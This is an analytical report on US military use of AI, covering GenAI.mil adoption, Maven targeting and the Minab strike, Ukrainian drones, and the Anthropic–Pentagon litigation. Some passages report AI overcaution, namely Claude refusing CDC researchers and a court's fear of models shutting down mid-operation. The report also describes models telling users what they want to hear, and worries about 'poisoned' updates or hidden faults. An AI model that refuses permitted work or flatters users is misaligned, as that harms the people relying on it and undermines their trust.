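| 31 August | More than 1.7 million | "Unique users" since launch |

That is about 43% of some three million eligible people by May and 57% by the end of August. Growth was fastest at the start. Dahut said the portal gained 500,000 users in its first week and a million in its first month, so the next 700,000 took more than six months. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the July figure, and the total had hardly changed by the day ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

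The table lists the same 1.3 million people both as regular users of the portal and as people who had used it at some point. The second description is almost certainly right, because Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) takes it from the Pentagon's own statement of 1 May. Michael's June claim that they used it "every day" is even less plausible than the first description. The Department of War said 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once in its first six months, so nearly all of them would have had to be daily users.

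The number of prompts gives a better idea of use. CDO Magazine (2026), citing a Pentagon post, reported more than 57 million prompts by 22 May. That is about 44 for each of the 1.3 million users in five and a half months, or one every four days. The total averages about 350,000 prompts a day, so at most about 350,000 people used the portal on an average day. Use may have been rising over the period. Some people surely rely on the portal heavily, which means that many others had hardly used it.

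The custom agents look similar. The May post counted 870,000 agent sessions, an average of fewer than nine for each of the 100,000 or more agents staff had built.

Civilian figures are hard to compare with these. The Pentagon's 57% is higher than the 40% of US adults in the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, but that survey dates from August 2024 and included people with no employer to give them a chatbot. The survey's estimate of the share of working hours that involve AI allows a rough comparison of use. The 57 million prompts average 19 for each of three million staff. Assuming a 40-hour week, each prompt would have to account for about 15 minutes of work for GenAI.mil to reach even 0.5% of working hours, the bottom of the civilian range.

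Some prompts replace that much work, but many are quick questions, so the Pentagon was probably behind civilian workplaces in hours of use during those months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Pentagon because many soldiers and sailors don't work at desks, the portal was new, and the count leaves out the military's other AI tools. But Michael told the June audience that the department was trying to catch up with "what's basic in the commercial world".

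### How staff reacted

A pop-up on government computers announced the portal with the words "I want YOU to use AI". Some staff thought someone had hacked them. The same day, Hegseth wrote to the force that every member should log in and use the portal immediately. Just over a week later, DefenseScoop interviewed staff for *The era of GenAI.mil is here* and found opinions sharply divided.

An infantry corporal used Gemini to write standard operating procedures for his company and said it covered things he had not thought of. A senior Army official considered it one of the best models the military had given them, if not the best. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans from it, but they lacked the proper military terms and contained some "AI slop". A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use it until someone explained which tasks it was for.

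Several people complained that they had received no training. The Department of War had promised free training for everyone at launch, and by June 50,000 people, about 3% of users, had signed up, with a waiting list. These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous interviews in the first days of a single product, and reporters tend to hear from people with strong views.

The Pentagon's own examples are more flattering. In three months, a user at Navy Recruiting Command built a personnel database that officials said would otherwise have taken several years. Michael described a report to Congress that took five hours to draft and would otherwise have taken staff 200. Officials picked these cases and gave no figures for errors or time spent checking the results.

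### What happened to the military's own chatbots

The military had chatbots before GenAI.mil. The Pentagon set up a group called Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study generative AI, and the services later used their own tools, including the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, and a commercial product called AskSage. Some staff could use a language model on sensitive data well before December 2025, so the time between the releases of ChatGPT and GenAI.mil overstates how long the military went without one.

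GenAI.mil soon displaced many of the earlier tools. By early February 2026 the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force had made it their standard platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Air Force was closing NIPRGPT, while the Army let staff keep using its existing tools. Only the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was still developing its own main chatbot, Ask Hamilton.

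One defence official said that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil did less than NIPRGPT had. The older tools let a unit assemble a set of trusted documents and have the model look up its answers there. Gemini could search documents too, but the official said that by default it also drew on stored web pages, and that an untrained user would not know to switch this off. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy". Another official feared that the department was locking itself into a collection of separate commercial products.

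The services had shown that they could build a secure chatbot and fit it to military work, but they could not easily keep replacing the model inside it as companies released better ones. For an office that needs answers only from its own regulations, a well-chosen set of documents may matter more than the newest model, and closing NIPRGPT could have left such an office worse off. The Pentagon has kept at least one of its own tools, an AI-supported search tool called GAMECHANGER, by moving it onto the portal alongside the commercial models.

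## What has been observed of AI in military operations

Drafting memos with a chatbot is much the same at the Pentagon as at a bank, so the strongest argument that militaries lead in fielding AI comes from its use in war, especially in choosing targets for air strikes.

### From drone video to a targeting system

Project Maven began in 2017, when the US military was recording far more video than its analysts could watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images.

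Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge of Project Maven. The project's first product was computer vision software that picked out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, and Palantir became the main supplier.

The name "Maven" now covers two things. The programme still produces image-recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform that shows staff the results alongside other data. Sources include phone locations, social media, radar, and infrared sensors that work in the dark, as Toh and Ayoub describe. By 2024 the installation at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. CSIS's account and the Pentagon's own demonstrations suggest that a strike goes roughly like this:

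1. The platform gathers the data on one map.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
5. The chain of command approves the strike, and the user sends the order from the same screen.
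6. Drones or satellites film the result so that analysts can judge the damage.

Cameron Stanley, head of the Pentagon's AI office, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor recalled that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Palantir added a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, to the system in late 2024. Staff could question it in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders could sort targets by type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the model also drafted a legal justification for each strike. These accounts are less certain than the six steps, because CSIS relied partly on unpublished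 Palantir documents and on demonstrations of features Palantir was still planning.

As with the Pentagon's later chatbots, companies built most of Maven's AI, although the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency managed the production of computer-vision models. Maven is therefore evidence that the military led in fielding AI, but most of the inventions were commercial. The idea also has a partial civilian parallel, since Toh and Ayoub compare the Pentagon's wider plan for connecting sensors and weapons to Uber, which matches drivers to passengers.

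### How Maven spread and what it cost

Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract that would give thousands of users at five of the military's main operational headquarters access to the Maven Smart System. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the contract's original ceiling at $480 million and says the Pentagon raised it to $1.3 billion in May 2025. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the related Joint Fires Network.

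By May 2025 Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September. These figures roughly fit Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. But counting back from May 2025 at that rate gives about 5,000 users in May 2024 and 10,000 that November, fewer than the "tens of thousands" that Palantir told Congress in 2024 Maven already had.

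As with GenAI.mil, having a Maven account does not mean using it regularly. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* reports that about 5,500 Marines, a small part of the service, had used the system by July 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* says that Marines at every level of the commands covered could have accounts from October. NATO has also bought Maven, and Poland signed its own contract in November, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

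### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most cited measure of Maven's value comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. The corps did this through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which participants practised the whole process from finding a target to firing at it, first in simulations and later with live rounds. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

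With Maven, the corps used about 20 staff to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US history.

That is a reduction of 99%, but Maven may not account for all of it. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps was firing at practice targets. Satellites, communications and weapons also improved in the intervening 20 years. Probasco does not publish the measure of performance, because the system is still in operational use. Even if the real gain in output per person were only a tenth as large, one person would be doing the work of ten.

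Army leaders want to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to strike a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The study does not report that anyone has achieved this rate.

The corps developed Maven in almost the opposite way from how the Army developed IVAS. Developers delivered changes every 90 days, and each cycle ended in an exercise that quickly showed whether the changes worked. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers asked the developers to improve it, and at times they switched algorithms off. At least 21 companies took part, and the Army could drop one without stopping the project. Some companies worked at a loss or before they had a contract, so the public price understates what this stage of development cost.

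Maven could support both Posen's and Rosen's theories. Work, a civilian leader, backed an unconventional officer, as Posen would expect. But the project also needed General Michael Kurilla, who championed it at the 18th Airborne Corps and later at Central Command. Kurilla judged it by how efficiently soldiers could target with it, which left the developers free to change their plans.

### The US campaign in Iran

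The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The White House gave the same total. Its published categories include about 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which leaves some 8,000 unexplained. The total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available and on orders from Washington, so it does not measure the software's effect. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets hit on the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier figure.

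Claude's part in the war is only partly on record. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's. Claude's role in particular strikes is known only from press reports, many based on unnamed sources. The same is true of the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. Pentagon officials declined to confirm Claude's reported role in it.

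Israel also used Maven against Iran, according to five unnamed people cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An Israeli military official said that by 11 March Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. If the five unnamed people are right, two armed forces were using the same commercial product, and any difference between them would come from their data and staff.

### The school at Minab

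On the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall put up some time between 2013 and 2016 separated the two.

Early accounts of the school strike in Iran blamed people rather than AI. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that the building was labelled as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed it to Central Command. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets the military had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped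 to find unknown or moving ones. An internet search could have shown that the building was a school.

In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon inquiry. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports, citing Bloomberg, that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds, from the same Bloomberg report, that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes. No member of the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm had reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams, and Military Times reports that the group assessing civilian casualties at Central Command went from ten people to one.

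The two explanations are compatible. People failed to update the record, and others apparently trusted the software to catch the mistake, which it was not designed to do. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called Bloomberg's account inaccurate and thought human error was likely, but deferred to the final report. After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and an unnamed person said the tools had already found anomalies. If that is right, such tools might have prevented the strike had they been in place.

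### How often the software is wrong

In Pentagon data first published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures predate the Iran war, and CSIS reports that Maven has improved greatly since 2024, though it gives no new error rate. The figures measure how well the software labels objects before an analyst checks them, so they do not mean that 40% of strikes hit the wrong target.

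A model's stated confidence may not indicate how accurate it is. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its stated confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data.

Humans also make targeting errors. Sullivan cites military research that attributes about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Judging Maven fairly would require comparing the error rates of analysts working with and without it under the same time pressure. Nobody has published that comparison for Iran. Even a low error rate matters at this volume of strikes, since 1% of 13,000 targets would be 130 mistakes.

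### Israel's own tools and American cloud services

The Israeli military developed its best-known targeting systems, Lavender and the Gospel, in-house. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, a sample check had found Lavender wrong in about 10% of cases, and some officers spent only 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants and that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

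The Israeli military used commercial AI in a supporting role. In February 2025 an Associated Press investigation, based on interviews and internal company data and documents, found that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was almost 200 times as high by March 2024 as just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which staff could then check against its own targeting systems. In May 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had supplied AI and cloud services. It said it had found no evidence that the military had used them to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

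The growth in military use of AI is much better documented than its effects. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the only evidence in some suspects' files was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which turned out to list students taking exams. Toh and Ayoub also cite reports that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence contributed to strikes that killed scores of civilians, and that facial recognition errors led to wrongful arrests. None of these reports gives an overall error rate.

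### Guidance for drones in Ukraine

Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres of flight. AI guidance is meant to let the drone reach its target without that link. The pilot selects the target on a screen, so the software, running on a small computer on the drone, only has to follow it from one video frame to the next and steer towards it.

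Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for CSIS, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Bondar and Matviyuk seem to be describing different tasks, since steering towards a target that a pilot has already found is much easier than finding it.

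Matviyuk's company leaves the final decision to a human operator, as do all the other Ukrainian drone makers that spoke to Military Times. But Matviyuk wants operators to do less, and thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives against targets in the open.

Companies build most of this technology, but many of them work mainly for the armed forces, and none needs a frontier model. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones from well-funded US start-ups made errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. Firms whose products were used against the enemy every week seem to have had the advantage.

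### Units' own reports and trials with a comparison group

Most claims about the time AI saves come from people who built the tool or sell it. Sankar made the boldest such claim on American television in October 2026, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* ("Palantir says the Pentagon no longer uses Anthropic's models"). Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, described his team's work at a conference that MeriTalk covered. CSIS repeats an estimate from an unnamed official. The US Air Force ran a more useful test in 2025, giving the same planning problems to people and to software.

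| Task | Before, or without AI | With AI | Source | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning 1,000 strikes in a day | 50 people for two weeks | One person for four hours | Palantir's technology chief | None published |
| Targeting with Maven | Speed before Maven | 50 times faster (tenfold from computer vision, fivefold from language models) | Unnamed official | None published |
| A cyber task in the 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours | 15 hours | Head of the team that built the tool | The same work beforehand |
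| An incident report for the football World Cup | About 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Head of the team that built the tool | The same work beforehand |
| Air Force battle plans | Three plans in 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds | US Air Force | People given the same problem |

Sankar's claim implies a roughly thousandfold saving in labour, assuming the 50 planners worked 40-hour weeks. The software is unlikely to account for all of this, because many people must still gather the intelligence, check it and approve the strikes. The claim probably covers only one stage of the work.

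Hetrick's figures are more believable because the tasks are narrow. The cyber tool came out of work in a tent beside the soldiers who would use it, much as Maven did. But like the Pentagon's success stories from GenAI.mil, Hetrick's figures don't include error rates or the time spent checking, so they provide very little information about the average unit.

In the Air Force trial, the software was about 400 times faster per plan. But Major General Robert Claude, who described the results in September 2025, said that not all of its plans were viable. The faults were fairly subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, so a hurried officer might have missed them.

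The software did better in a later trial in the same series. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best program's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced in about 19 minutes. This is some of the strongest public evidence that AI can outperform officers at a military planning task. However, the comparison favours the software because it measures the best of several programs against the people as a group. The trials also used prepared problems, and nobody was trying to feed the planners false information.

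The trials used companies' software, so even here the military mostly contributed the problems, the officers and the scoring. These are hard for a civilian laboratory to get, and they would give the Pentagon a good basis for leading in the fielding of AI if it ran such trials regularly.

### Why the largest models stay in data centres

Frontier models run on racks of specialised chips, so soldiers have to reach them over a network and lose access if the enemy jams their signal. A drone's computer also has to be light, use little power and react in a fraction of a second. Armed forces therefore use the largest models mainly at headquarters and small image-recognition models in weapons.

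OpenAI's contract for classified networks provides its models only through the cloud. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* quotes Mulligan's explanation that autonomous systems have to run their models on the device itself. Cloud-only access therefore lets OpenAI stop anyone from building its models directly into weapons or sensors, but staff can still use them to help choose the target of a strike.

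Data centres can be targets, as when Iran attacked an Amazon facility in Bahrain. The Pentagon is also short of suitable computing. Mazol told the September conference that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Partly for that reason, it has asked Congress for computing infrastructure under a programme called AI Arsenal. The government would own the data centres and contractors would run them.

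An army can avoid part of the problem by using open-weight models, which it can shrink to fit smaller hardware. Sankar said in October that Maven now uses Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron alongside models from xAI, OpenAI and Google.

### Models made for soldiers

Several start-ups think general-purpose models are the wrong starting point for military use. Smack Technologies, co-founded by Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, raised $32 million in early 2026 to build what it calls a frontier laboratory for national security. It plans one set of products that work like familiar chatbots but are trained on military intelligence and operators' experience, and another set for remote battlefields.

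Markoff argues that the knowledge needed to plan a large raid is not on the internet or in military manuals. Planners must decide which aircraft, sensors and munitions have to be where, sometimes to the second, and he said that models like Claude could not do those calculations. That was a competitor's opinion of early 2026 models, and general-purpose models have improved quickly since. A general model can also pass the arithmetic to specialised planning software. Markoff's argument about data is stronger, and it matches Horowitz's point about the need for specialised data.

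Jason Rathje, who runs the public-sector business of another start-up, webAI, said that defence organisations want control over the model, the data and the machines. The Army has similar aims for Project Aria, an effort to develop models and tools for soldiers' own problems. Pete Walker of the defence company IntelliGenesis complained that the big models tend to tell users what they want to hear. His company is developing a method to make a model challenge the assumptions in a question. Models that run without a network would still need such a method.

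Sherman Williams, who invests in military AI start-ups, concedes that none of them will beat the frontier laboratories on tests of reasoning. He argues that a model 85% as capable as GPT-5 is still better if it works on a poor battlefield network and GPT-5 cannot be reached. That is true for a soldier with no connection, but the 85% figure is illustrative, and GPT-5 is no longer the leading model. Many of these start-ups adapt open-weight models, which the Army could also do. The most useful test would therefore compare a start-up's product with the open-weight model it adapts, using a military task and no network.

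## Court records of what happens when a supplier sets limits

A military that licenses AI models from companies can lose access to one over a contract clause. The Pentagon has clashed with two leading AI companies, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026, over what the military may do with their products. The dispute with Anthropic reached two federal courts, where both sides filed emails, memos and sworn statements. These filings are the best public evidence about who controls military access to frontier AI when supplier and customer disagree.

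### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

Google was helping to build Project Maven's image-recognition software when more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in April 2018. They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract, which ran into 2019. Pichai then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

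The Pentagon turned to other suppliers and did not punish Google. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and ten months later its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil. The protest left the Pentagon without one strong supplier for this kind of work, but only for a few years.

Surveys from that period suggest AI workers objected to weapons much more than to military work in general. Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020) and found most of them positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous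 weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to current opinion inside the frontier laboratories. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the Anthropic case, contains some newer evidence. Lin cites a brief by 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that the Pentagon's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of AI. Because the signatories chose to take part, the brief can't show how many of their colleagues agree.

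### Anthropic's two exceptions

The limits that caused the 2026 dispute had applied since March 2025, when the Pentagon began using Claude Gov. The usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and also awarded it the 2025 prototype agreement.

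In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. His case for the weapons restriction was mainly technical. He said that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

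The Pentagon's reason was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

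Even if the Pentagon wanted neither thing, Michael worried about who would settle doubtful cases if it signed. In a sworn statement, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Anthropic objected to the word "illegal" in Parnell's assurance because it thought the law had gaps. Both sides wanted the final say over the same borderline cases, and a promise to obey the law could not settle who would have it.

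Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on Pentagon systems. It could not see what staff typed into Claude, so they could have broken the terms without its knowledge. However, Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, which later mattered a great deal in court.

### From ultimatum to designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that the two threats were contradictory, since invoking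 the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while designating it a risk meant treating it as a threat.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day.

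After the announcement, Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March. Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington. It needed two cases because one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the designations. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed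 a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. Their questions for the May hearing, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), included whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two judges to one.

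| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad intent | Required | Not required |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
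| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the ban on contractors | Upheld the designation |

The judges interpreted two laws with different wording. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and saw nothing covert in a company openly insisting on its contract terms. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

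National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 law differs in referring to any person and in ending its list of dangers with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must imply bad motives because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. On that reading, a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks. Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

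The majority's practical concern was that a model might refuse to work when soldiers depended on it. In a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Commanders have good reason to want to know in advance what a tool will refuse to do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he similarly objected that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

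Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a risk. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same would apply to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. The law requires the defence secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both points, so these conditions may not restrain a future secretary much.

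The wording of the laws explains only part of the disagreement. The courts also interpreted some of the same events differently. In 2025 Claude refused prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists refusals at one agency among the evidence that persuaded the majority. Lin noted that the health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. This was apparently the incident in which, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation. Lin found that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company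 did not object.

On free speech, the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and Michael's risk assessment supports both views. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, which fits the majority's view that this was a contract dispute. He also wrote that the risk rose further when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which fits Lin's view that the government was punishing criticism. The majority could point out that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without being penalised. Lin answered that Anthropic had also kept its usage limits for two years without being penalised, and that the threats began only after the argument became public.

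### What a supplier can take back

The two sides came closer on one technical question. Michael warned in a sworn statement of 17 March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

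NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to every company's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the others. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. These tests can show how a model answers the questions testers think to ask, but they might miss a hidden fault.

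The evidence about shutting Claude off is also relevant to other disputes between armies and AI suppliers. A supplier can refuse to provide its next model, but it may be unable to withdraw one that already runs on an army's own network. The army would then fall behind gradually as competitors' models improved, rather than lose its AI overnight.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case on 13 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. MeriTalk reports that they called the designation process a "sham" because the Pentagon announced its decision before giving its reasons.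 The officials had served under presidents of both parties and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence.

The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 5 December.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case, although full courts seldom do so, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with California also improve Anthropic's chances. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while other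 federal agencies may still use it.

### Moving off Claude

Hegseth had given the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, until the end of August. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September. The Pentagon missed both deadlines. On 10 September, when about 90% of the classified work had moved, Michael promised to finish by the end of the month. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson who later confirmed that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The confirmation seems to have come in early October, so the Pentagon met Michael's target or came very close, about seven months after the original order.

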